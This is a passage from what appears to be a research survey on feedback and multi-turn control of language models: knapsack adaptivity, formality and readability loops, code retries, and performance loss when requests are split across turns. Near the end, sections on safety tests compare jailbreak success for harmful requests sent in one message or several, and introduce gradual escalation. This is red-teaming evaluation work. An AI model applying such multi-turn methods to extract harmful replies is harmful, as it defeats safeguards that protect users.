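An input can also affect how much the next observation reveals. In Corva's example, a sensor becomes noisier as the system moves away from the position where it measures best. Staying at that position gives about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and moving two units away gives about 0.17. In a conversation, asking the model to number its sentences may not improve the text, but it makes the next draft easier to check.

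Probing uses up part of the budget, so it isn't always worthwhile. In a simulation from *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller of an unstable system does nothing for the first three steps, because exploration wouldn't be worthwhile in that region. It then applies a random input for one step and quickly learns the unknown parameters. Computing the best balance between steering and probing is generally intractable, so practical controllers use approximations.

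Bar-Shalom and Tse identified a condition under which probing, or choosing inputs to gain information, doesn't help. In Corva's summary, the condition holds when inputs can change the state but not how accurately the controller knows it. Reading the measurements may still be very valuable in such a system.

A controller that gets feedback may also use it poorly. Xu and colleagues tested this with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Battleship and Minesweeper, games in which the player has to discover a hidden layout. One player formed a single hypothesis at each step and acted on it. Another, a program called HELiX, had the model generate several hypotheses consistent with the feedback so far. If one action suited all of them, the program took it, and otherwise it explored. HELiX earned more reward in both games within the same number of moves, but it made more model calls per move, so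 the comparison doesn't hold compute constant.

### The adaptivity gap

In the quiz, the ratio between the best adaptive policy and the best script is kᵀ, which has no upper limit. Other problems have a small limit. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, introduced a general measure for this, the adaptivity gap. It is the largest ratio, over all instances I of a problem, between the expected values of the best adaptive and the best nonadaptive policies:

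adaptivity gap = sup ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

A gap of 1 means that adapting never helps. In the stochastic knapsack problem, each item has a known value and a random size, which is revealed only when the item goes into the knapsack. Packing stops at the first item that doesn't fit, and that item's value isn't counted. A nonadaptive policy fixes the order of items in advance, while an adaptive policy chooses each item after seeing how much space remains.

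In one of their examples, the knapsack has a capacity of 1 and there are three items worth 1 each:

- Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability.
- Item 2 always has size 0.8.
- Item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability.

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. It packs two items if item 1 has size 0.2 and one item if it has size 0.6, for an average value of 1.5. The adaptive policy also starts with item 1. If item 1 has size 0.2, the policy adds item 2, which fits exactly. Otherwise it tries item 3, which fits half the time. This raises the average value to 1.75, which is 7/6 of the fixed order's average.

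Dean and colleagues prove that the gap for this problem is at most 4 for any set of items. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the best known lower bound from 1.25 to about 1.37. They also study a riskier variant in which an overflow forfeits everything packed so far. The gap there is between 2 and 8.47, and a single look at the remaining space can multiply the best nonadaptive result by up to 1.69. As motivation, they mention repeated prompting of a language model, where each look takes money and time "even though the incremental benefits are often small". They don't measure those benefits.

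Scoring explains part of the difference between the knapsack and the quiz. A knapsack policy keeps credit for the items that fit, while one wrong answer fails the whole quiz. If the quiz gave a point for each correct answer, the adaptive user would score three and a script would average 1.5, a ratio of 2 instead of 8. But partial credit doesn't always keep the gap small. An abstract on Microsoft's website describes a related packing problem in which each item uses a random selection of d resources, and the adaptivity gap can be as large as the square root of d.

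Being able to undo a choice can matter just as much. Suppose there are 100 items worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to take no space or slightly more than the whole knapsack. If every insertion is final, any policy packs just under one item on average, and seeing the sizes doesn't help because the items are interchangeable. If the packer can remove an item that doesn't fit, the average rises to 50. Dean and colleagues use a general form of this example to explain why they treat insertions as final. Their bound of 4 is therefore a poor guide to a controller that can delete a bad turn and try another.

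### When feedback is worth nothing

The simplest case is a deterministic target model that the controller already understands, since reading a reply then only confirms a prediction.

Feedback also has no value when the same next message is best after every possible reply. If the quiz accepted "whichever answer is correct", a script could send that three times and always pass. The same is true of the knapsack problem when item sizes follow an exponential distribution. Dean and colleagues cite earlier work showing that packing items in order of value per unit of expected size is then optimal, so the packer can fix the order at the start even though the sizes are random.

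A reading may also contain no information about what determines success. If a judge assigns scores at random, an adaptive policy that uses them is only choosing among scripts at random. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller that gathers no information about the system as open-loop. A perfectly accurate reading can be just as useless if it measures the wrong thing, such as the number of commas when the goal is a certain reading level.

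Finally, the controller needs a message that can still change the outcome. Jiang and colleagues' word counts were exact, but when the requested change was small, one model's median change was zero. After a wrong answer in the quiz, reading the remaining statements can't make that attempt succeed. Once the budget has run out, the user can still count the words in the summary but can't ask for another draft.

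## Does feedback help to control ordinary properties of text?

Strong models can write a text of an exact length when they get feedback, but they would rarely manage this by starting afresh. On programming tasks, small models do at least as well by discarding a failed attempt and starting afresh as they do with feedback. Two experiments on style, one on formality and one on reading level, also report gains from feedback. Neither compares feedback with an equal number of attempts made without it, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts.

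### Stories with a requested formality

Cheng and colleagues prompted three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write stories with a specified formality between 0% and 100%. A neural network scored each story's formality on this scale. If a story missed the target, a program prompted the model to try again, giving the requested and measured scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Conversations started from various opening lines written by another model and lasted up to five turns.

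The first request contained only the instruction in the 0-shot condition. The 5-shot condition added five short sample texts with their formality, from 0% to 100%.

The experiment measured the controllable set, meaning the parts of the scale that conversations can reach from at least 90% of the opening lines. Cheng and colleagues divided the scale into ten bands, drew the requested figures at random and recorded where the stories landed. Their sampling bound says how many conversations this takes. If a story lands in a band with probability at least p, then m conversations all miss that band with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bands, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N times as large, so it stays below δ if

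N(1 − p)ᵐ ≤ δ

Solving for m gives the formula in the discussion of reachability, where ten bands required 104 samples. To check the bound, Cheng and colleagues treated 10,000 stories by Gemma3-4B as the truth and repeated the sampling 200 times. The guarantee held, though about 40 conversations would have been enough. A second bound gives the minimum number of opening lines, which is 57 with their settings.

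Without examples, the controllable set grew over the five turns, but no model covered the whole scale and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B still did not.

Cheng and colleagues then compared examples with feedback by comparing the first reply in the 5-shot condition with the fifth reply in the 0-shot condition. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale with examples and no feedback, while SmolLM3-3B covered more with feedback and no examples. The prompt with examples also needed only one model call.

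Examples and feedback may work in similar ways, since both give the model scored texts. A phrase like "25% formal" has no agreed meaning, and a sample text with a score shows the model how the scale is applied. In the sample dialogues, Qwen3-4B picked the example nearest to the requested figure and changed a few words. With feedback, the scored text is the model's own last story. After four corrections the model has four such texts, but they may all have similar scores, whereas the prepared examples are spread evenly across the scale.

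A model can also cover the whole scale without following requests, for example by writing 80% formal text when asked for 20% and the reverse. In one of the paper's image tests, two models reached every level of colour saturation, although the correlation between requested and produced levels was below 0.1. On formality, Qwen3-4B did well on both coverage and accuracy, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 after five examples and five turns. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

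Although the model received both the requested and the measured figure, its stories often overshot the target rather than approaching it step by step. The overshoots of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were more visible in the 5-shot condition. Some conversations got stuck. In one, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31% and its first reply scored 99.72%. The next three scored between 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth repeated the second word for word. But in another conversation, a single correction moved a story from 64.04% to 76.31%, almost exactly the requested 76.19%.

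A model's success on one property is a poor guide to its success on another. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate model on formality, but when the goal was a particular average word length, it covered only 7% of the range with examples and five turns. Under the same conditions, Gemma3-4B covered 61% and SmolLM3-3B covered 18%.

### Would "try again" have worked as well?

The controllable set may have grown over five turns regardless of what the feedback contained. A second story usually differs from the first even if the message between them is only "please try again", and a story in a new band counts toward the measure whether or not anyone asked for it. The experiment has no control condition with the same number of uninformative messages. Resampling could not have served as that control in the main runs, because the models were deterministic and would have written the same story in every fresh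 conversation.

Some evidence suggests that uninformed revision soon stops helping. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their own answers to a question-answering test up to five times without outside information, and the benefit levelled off after the first pass. But aimless variation could help more with stories, where the aim is to fill ten bands of a formality scale rather than to find a right answer.

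The formality experiment may also underestimate how much feedback can help, because it used a single template that always repeated the original target. A better controller could adjust the request, for example by asking for 40% after a request for 25% produced a story at 12%. The results therefore apply to one simple policy and don't establish an upper limit on what feedback can do.

The results for length are similar to those for formality. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that length feedback consistently reduced errors in summaries and biographies compared with prompts that only stated the target, whether that target was a number of tokens, words or sentences. Examples also helped generation with feedback more than they helped plain prompting, which is consistent with the finding that Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B needed both feedback and examples to cover the whole formality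 scale.

### Editing a passage to a reading level

The readability study by Zhou and colleagues gives the controller more to do. Its measure is the average of four standard formulas that estimate a US school grade from features such as sentence length and word complexity. Each of five levels corresponds to a band of grades, from 6 to 8 for Level 1 up to 14 to 20 for Level 5. The loop starts with an existing passage and a target level, and proceeds as follows:

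1. Code computes the passage's grade, g. If g is in the band, the loop ends.
2. Otherwise, code chooses a type of edit: replacing words, restructuring sentences, or both.
3. The model makes that edit and leaves the rest of the passage alone.
4. Code checks what share of the source's names, numbers and keywords is still there. It combines the three shares with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and rejects the edit if the result is below 0.72 (for some edits, 0.85).
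5. Code keeps the edit if the passage is now in the band or closer to its centre. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries another type of edit.

The loop stops after five rounds even if the passage is still outside the band. Distance is D = |g − c| / h, where g is the passage's grade, c is the centre of the band and h is half its width. If the target is grades 10 to 12, then c = 11 and h = 1, so a passage that starts at grade 14 has D = 3. An edit that lowers the grade to 12.5 halves the distance, so the code keeps that edit. If the next edit raises the grade to 13, the code discards it. An edit that reaches 11.8 ends the loop because the passage is then inside the band.

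The loop therefore uses the reading score both to help choose the next request, which is feedback in the sense of choosing messages, and to decide which replies to keep, which is closer to resampling. The loop needed fewer than two rounds on average, but it may still have been merely resampling until something passed, since a passage that starts near its band may need only one lucky edit. Zhou and colleagues argue that the low average rules this out. An arm with the same filter but a neutral request, such as "revise this passage", would show how much the choice of edit contributes.

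Two models took part in both tasks, and both did much better with the loop. GPT-5-mini rose from 31.6% in single-shot jobs to 92.5% in the loop, and Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 21.1% to 98.8%. A change of models therefore doesn't explain the loop's large advantage, which was measured over 240 loop runs and 114 single-shot jobs. The different starting material might explain part of it, since Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the loop's passages were already in or near their target band.

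Zhou and colleagues call their success rates "close to tautological" as evidence of how difficult the texts are, because the same measure guides the edits and is used to judge the result. Splitting a long sentence lowers the estimated grade even if readers don't find the text any easier. The content check has a similar weakness, because changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" keeps every name and number. Even so, up to 7.5% of runs never reached the target band.

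### Three tries instead of a loop

The loop averaged fewer than two edit rounds, so it needed roughly three texts per run, counting the starting passage. Three independent single-shot tries are therefore a natural comparison. Single-shot success rates were 21.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 31.6% for GPT-5-mini, so the resampling formula gives chances of 51% and 68% that at least one of three tries falls in the band. This would close about 38% of the gap between single-shot and loop success rates for Grok 4.1 Fast and 60% for GPT-5-mini.

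The estimate is rough. A single-shot job averaged about two model calls, so three jobs would take about six. Zhou and colleagues report that the loop used between 8,754 and 19,605 tokens per accepted passage but give no such figure for the single-shot jobs, so the two can't be compared exactly at equal token use.

The formula probably overestimates how much resampling would help here, because the errors were systematic. The average single-shot passage was about 2 to 3 grades too easy at Levels 1 and 2, about 6 grades too hard at Level 3, and about 9 to 12 grades too hard at Levels 4 and 5. Suppose that all of GPT-5-mini's successes came from two of the five levels. It would then succeed 79% of the time at those two levels and never at the others, so three tries would raise its overall success rate to only 40%, instead of the 68% the formula gives.

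If errors are systematic, a user might also correct for them by adjusting the request, with no feedback during a run. Zhou and colleagues did this for length. Passages in pilot runs were too short, so at Level 1 the program asked for 40% more words than the target. The same could work for some reading levels. Requests for Level 3 produced passages at about grade 17 on average, which is the centre of the Level 5 band, so a user who wants Level 5 might do better to ask for Level 3. This would not work for the middle of the scale, because requests for Level 2 averaged about grade 6 or 7, and no request produced an average between that and grade 16. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task needs feedback rather than a better prompt, but they didn't try improving the prompt.

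### Informative feedback against plain retries

A fair test gives every arm the same number of attempts and varies only what the model sees between them. Recent work on programming does this, since a computer can run the tests and report exactly what failed. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used 378 short Python tasks and three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model wrote one program per task. When the program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts, in one of four conditions:

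- A fresh start repeated the original task and nothing else.
- A bare notice added the failed program and the fact that it was incorrect.
- Test feedback added the failed program, the input on which it failed, and the expected and actual results.
- Feedback with reflection also told the model to diagnose the error in words before rewriting.

The bare notice serves as a placebo because it gives the model another look at its own program without any information about the error. The table shows the percentage of all tasks solved after eight retries.

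| Model size | Fresh start | Bare notice | Test feedback | Feedback with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test feedback did not do significantly better than the bare notice at any model size. For the two smaller models, the bare notice did significantly worse than a fresh start. The 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well in all conditions, but reflection took 2.5 times as many output tokens as a fresh start. The usual comparison, which is only with a model's first attempts, would have hidden all of these results. By that measure, the smallest model appears to gain 12.2 percentage points from test feedback, but it gains 18.3 points from a fresh start.

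Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the attempt before, compared with 2 to 14% after a fresh start. Adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the harm. Including the failed program also harmed results in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder. The harm was larger for models that were already worse at the tasks, whose first programs are more often poor ones to build on.

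İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested still smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on harder cases. He kept 290 combinations of task and model in which none of eight earlier programs had passed, and allowed four new attempts in each condition. Showing the model only the failed program led to 8 solutions. Adding generic bullet points raised this to 11, and adding the facts from the failed test instead raised it to 26. Starting over without the failed program also led to 26. The content of the feedback mattered in this experiment, but it only made up for the harm of showing the failed code. This result is fragile, because the advantage of real facts over generic text reversed in a small separate sample.

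Both studies tested models far weaker than the current frontier, and Verma's results suggest that the penalty fades as models improve. But the methods ranked similarly with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, in *InteractBench* (2026). *InteractBench* uses interactive programming problems that reveal only part of their information at the start. GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% of them with five independent attempts, 67.7% with five rounds of feedback, and 71.4% with prompts that included a solved example. Feedback did reduce some kinds of failure, such as programs that would not compile.

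For ordinary prose, controls of this kind are only starting to appear. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares a second revision of open-ended answers with feedback to one without feedback that uses the same resources. However, it makes this comparison only on queries where feedback had already fixed the answer and revision without feedback had not, so the result can't be generalised to other queries. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a planned experiment on scientific explanations in which both arms get one revision, but only one arm receives a checking program's report.

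### Feedback on exact word counts

Jiang and colleagues report success rates in their word-count experiment for the first draft and after each of eight revisions, so we can estimate what nine independent tries, which use the same number of drafts, could achieve. The resampling formula overestimates this when some tasks are harder than others, so we treat its result as a ceiling. The middle column below applies the formula to the reported rates.

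| Model | Success on the first draft | Ceiling for nine fresh tries | Success after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 38% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 49% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 27% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 19% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 16% | 9.6% |

For the first four models, revision with exact feedback did far better than up to nine drafts without feedback could have done. This is much stronger evidence than the readability study provides, because both figures come from the same tasks and models. The last two models ended below the ceiling, so new drafts without feedback might have worked as well or better for them.

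The advantage has not been shown for every kind of requirement. On tasks that required particular words in particular places, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 33.3% of first drafts and 50.8% after eight revisions. Nine fresh drafts could produce at least one success on up to 97% of the tasks, but the true figure could be much lower because the model may fail some tasks every time. The data therefore don't show whether feedback helped more than starting again.

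The results probably differ from those in programming because a draft of the wrong length is still mostly usable and the count shows how much to add or cut, so staying close to the previous attempt helps. A failed program may rest on a wrong idea, in which case small repairs preserve the mistake, and a failed test doesn't show how far the program is from a correct one.

Even for word counts, the estimate compares revision with fresh tries, so it combines the benefit of seeing the last draft with the benefit of knowing the exact count. Telling the model only "wrong length, try again" after each draft would separate the two. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have to judge length without a count, as it did in its first drafts, about one in 20 of which had both an acceptable length and the required phrases.

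## What changes when the same request is spread over several messages?

On ordinary tasks, language models usually do worse when a request arrives in several messages than when the same content arrives in one. In the main experiment on this question, performance fell by more than a third, and recent models still show a loss. The size of the loss depends on the task, and translation showed none. In a 2024 set of safety tests, splitting the request slightly raised the rate of unwanted replies.

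The experiments in this section compare two ways of sending a given request to measure the effect of splitting it, which can be positive or negative. A negative effect doesn't contradict V1 ≤ VS(T), because that inequality concerns only the best single prompt and the best script.

### One instruction in several pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits about 600 instructions from existing tests into small pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages mention his sister, his hourly rate, the goal of 60 and the melting.

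GPT-4o proposed the pieces and worded them so that their order after the first one doesn't matter. The researchers then joined the pieces into a single prompt, both in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction whose joined version scored less than 80% as well as the original. They checked and edited the rest by hand. The experiment compared three conditions:

- In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one message.
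- In the concatenated condition, it received all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- In the piece-by-piece condition, each message in a conversation revealed at most one piece, and the model replied after each.

The concatenated condition is the important control because it uses nearly the same wording as the conversation. If rewording the instruction had caused the loss, the concatenated prompts would have shown it too.

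The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The first four were scored 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last two were scored on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment covered fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each ran ten times per instruction and condition at temperature 1, for a total of over 200,000 conversations. The models were not told that more information might follow. The table averages the scores that Laban and colleagues report for each model.

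| Task | Full | Concatenated | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction came piece by piece than when it came in full. The concatenated prompts kept 95.1% of the full score, so the loss from splitting alone is about 36%. That loss ranged from 23% for Python functions to 56% for database queries. The full and concatenated scores are close partly because the researchers had removed instructions on which models did badly when the pieces were joined. But this selection can't explain the much larger drop from the concatenated prompts to the conversations.

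The scoring even favoured the conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that a conversation received the score of its best answer at any turn, while a single prompt allowed only one attempt. A model could therefore earn full marks in a conversation for a lucky early guess.

In four of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It read each reply and chose which piece to reveal next, for example to answer a question from the model. Captions and summaries had no simulated user because the model had to produce an answer at every turn. Those conversations were therefore close to scripted, yet performance on both tasks was about a third lower than with the concatenated prompts, so the loss doesn't depend on a user who reads the replies.

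### Lower ability or lower reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in ability and a rise in unreliability, both measured over the ten runs of each instruction. Ability is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what a model achieves in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When models received the instruction piece by piece instead of in full, ability fell by 16%, which was not statistically significant, while unreliability rose by 112%. For GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71 and the 10th from 68 to 24.

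The split into ability and reliability depends heavily on the choice of percentile. On a task with right and wrong answers, two successes in ten runs are enough for an ability score of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to two therefore keeps the same ability score, although its average falls from 100 to 20. The result shows that good answers usually remained possible in the split format, but they may have become less likely.

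The models could still produce good answers, so trying again can recover much of the loss if someone can recognise a good answer. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, preferably after gathering all the requirements into one message.

Reducing randomness helped single prompts much more than conversations. With GPT-4o at temperature zero, the gap between good and bad runs was 2.8 points for full instructions and 5.8 for concatenated ones, but about 30 for conversations. In a conversation, any small difference that remains in an early reply becomes part of the context for every later one.

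### When splitting does no harm

The number of messages matters less than whether the request is split at all. In a further test, Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, but their performance fell comparatively little with further division. The instructions were unusually complex, so simpler ones might show a more gradual decline.

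In translation, by contrast, splitting the request seemed to have no substantial effect. Laban and colleagues had models translate ten German sentences into English, giving them the sentences either concatenated in one message or two at a time over several messages. They scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. GPT-4o scored 38.5 with the concatenated text and 40.9 with the split text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 43.4 and 42.1.

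The likely reason is that a new German sentence doesn't make the translation of the earlier ones wrong, whereas each new piece of the snowball problem can change the whole answer. A model that has been told everything except the melting rate may divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. When the model learns the melting rate, it has to abandon an answer already in its context.

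### What newer models lose

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the original experiment with newer models, from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because the article describes a comparison with concatenated prompts, and the original loss on that basis was about 36%.

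Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same six kinds of task to compare full instructions with conversations in five models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average losses were as follows:

| Model | Points lost in conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The most useful comparison is within this table, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.6 points less than GPT-4o, a much older model. Comparisons between the two studies are less reliable because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so differences in method alone can change the figure by 9 points. Li and colleagues ran all models at temperature zero and scored only the last reply. A high score on full instructions did not guarantee a small loss. Grok 4.5 had the highest full score of the five models, but GPT-5.6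 Luna lost less.

### Text that the user did not write

With a single prompt, the context contains only the user's text and any operator instructions. By the last turn of a conversation, it also contains several replies that the model wrote after seeing only part of the request. These replies are marked as the model's own turns, unlike those in a transcript pasted into a prompt.

Let m be the user's fixed messages and r one possible set of earlier replies. The chance of success at the last turn is then an average over all the replies that might have come before:

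P(success | m) = Σᵣ P(r | m) × P(success | m, r)

Suppose the model guesses too early in half of all conversations and asks a sensible question in the other half. If it succeeds 40% of the time after an early guess and 90% of the time after a question, it succeeds 65% of the time overall. A single prompt with all the information might succeed 90% of the time. The best conversations would be as good as the single prompt, but the average would be much worse, which is the pattern Laban and colleagues found.

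Several of their observations fit this account. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the instructions that draw early answers may also be harder. Answers got longer as conversations went on, and the last attempts were 20 to 300% longer than answers to single prompts. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in conversations than in the full condition, which suggests that the models kept parts of earlier attempts. In the programming experiments with retries, models similarly tended to stick with failed code.

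Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted. On five of the six tasks, models did better in the conversations where they wrote the shortest replies.

The strongest evidence in the original study that scattered information isn't the only problem comes from a variant in which the user restated every piece in one final message. That message contained all the information in the concatenated prompt, but the model also had the earlier conversation in its context. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary conversations, 76.6 with the restatement, and 90.9 with the concatenated prompt alone. The final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, which may have affected the result.

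### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li and colleagues directly tested whether the model's own earlier replies caused the loss in score. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final reply. If its earlier replies had caused the whole loss, this should have restored most of the score.

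Removing the models' replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. That recovered about a seventh of the average loss across the five models, which was 18.6 points. DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for much of the small average gain, because its score fell by 14.9 points. The other four models gained about 7 points on average, roughly 40% of what they had lost.

The effect varied just as much between tasks, with scores rising by 22.3 points for tool calls and falling by 13.3 for Python functions. An earlier reply can contain a wrong assumption, but also a half-finished program that the model needs. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

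A shorter context doesn't explain the gains. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average gain was 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

Li and colleagues then studied 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single prompt, replacing one reply at a time and letting the model rewrite the later ones. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The 63.7% figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because each conversation had about six replacements, and therefore about six chances to improve, and some changes were probably accidental. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential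 replacements three times at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

The model's own replies therefore cause some of the loss, but on average less than the original account suggests. Rewording may cause some of the rest, because Li and colleagues compared conversations to the original instructions rather than to the concatenated pieces. A series of identical "Acknowledged" replies is also unusual and may itself make a model perform worse.

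### Information that is present but not used

Models may also fail to combine what the user said at different times. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations referred to documents from the latest message, while documents from the second and third messages received only about 8% each, even though they were still in the context.

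Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied the internal workings of eight open models during conversations in which a user states requirements and the model has to query a database. When they prevented a model from using the part of the conversation where the user had stated a value, its accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. The models were therefore still drawing on the user's original words several turns later.

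After a user changed a requirement, the old value still influenced the models' queries, though less than half as strongly as when it was current. Qwen-7B left 687 requirements out of its queries. It omitted 197 of these even though its internal state indicated that the requirement was active and it did not prefer a wrong value. In another 230 cases, the requirement was not clearly represented as active, and many of the remaining cases were ambiguous.

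These experiments track requirements through a conversation but don't test how well the model would meet the same requirements if they were given in one message. They do make it unlikely that forgetting alone explains the whole loss. A longer context window wouldn't help when the model already has the information but doesn't use it.

Training can recover much of the performance lost when a request is spread over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five models largely closed the gap between multi-turn and single-prompt performance when they learned from their own behaviour on single prompts. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy losses of up to 65% when information arrives over several turns. They substantially reduced the loss by training models to keep a short running memory in place of the growing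 transcript. These models did better than models trained on whole transcripts, even when both received the whole transcript at test time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the loss comes from the interaction between user and model, not from the model's capability. Their evidence is that performance improves when another program uses records of past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. The high scores on concatenated prompts also support their claim about capability. But the loss matters just as much in practice for a system whose users add requirements as they go.

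### Safety tests in both formats

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent eight models the same harmful requests in one message and in several, and labelled 382 cases by hand. The messages were written in advance, so the study compares a single prompt with a scripted conversation. The success rate, meaning the share of cases in which the target model gave an unwanted reply, was 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, a difference of about 12 cases out of 382.

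The effect of spreading a request over several messages varied by model. Among the requests that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% succeeded only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, 33.3% succeeded only as a single message and none only when spread over several. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that testers should use both formats, since either one alone would miss some failures.

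That advice is sensible, but the figures for single models are weak evidence about the format. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus match 5 out of 12 and 1 out of 12, so they may rest on only 12 successful requests. If so, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Because replies are random, equally effective formats will also disagree on some requests. If a request succeeds half the time in either format, exactly one format will succeed in two thirds of the paired tries where at least one does. The total disagreement for Claude 3 Opus was lower, at 50%.

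When Gibbs and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had understood the request, the gap widened, with rates of 28.7% for one message and 36.1% for several. This comparison is less strictly paired because the requests that models understood may have differed between the two formats. All eight models are also several generations old.

Success rates for conversations are weak evidence about the effect of splitting a request unless the single-message baseline has the same content. A conversation may add explanations, context or a different framing, and any of these could change the result even if the user sent everything at once. Comparing the conversations in MultiBreak, a 2026 benchmark of multi-turn safety tests, with bare one-line requests would therefore mix the effects of splitting and added text. MultiBreak's results would be comparable with those of Gibbs and colleagues only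 if each single message contained everything in the matching conversation.

When such conversations were condensed into single prompts in a 2025 experiment, the single prompts often did as well or better. So a conversation's advantage over a short request may come largely from its content.

### The size and sign of the turn effect

For ordinary tasks in which each piece can change the answer, splitting the request lowers the score by roughly a third in the original experiments and by somewhat less with recent models. A controller that knows the whole request can avoid this loss by sending it in one message, so the turn effect is zero if no other script does better.

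The safety tests are consistent with a positive turn effect, but the average gain of 3.1 percentage points came from older models and few cases, and a better single prompt might remove it. None of these experiments searched for the best script or the best single prompt, so some requests could have a larger turn effect. They do show that adding turns is not an advantage in itself, even when the user sends the same information.

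## Does gradual escalation work better when each message answers the last reply?

In the most direct comparison so far, basing each message on the last reply made unwanted answers appear about twice as early, but it hardly changed the share of conversations that produced one within 20 turns. That comparison used simulated mental-health conversations, and its adaptive version also pushed the model harder, so feedback may explain only part of the effect. A test of whether models hold on to correct facts matched its scripted and adaptive users more closely and still found a gap between them after five turns.

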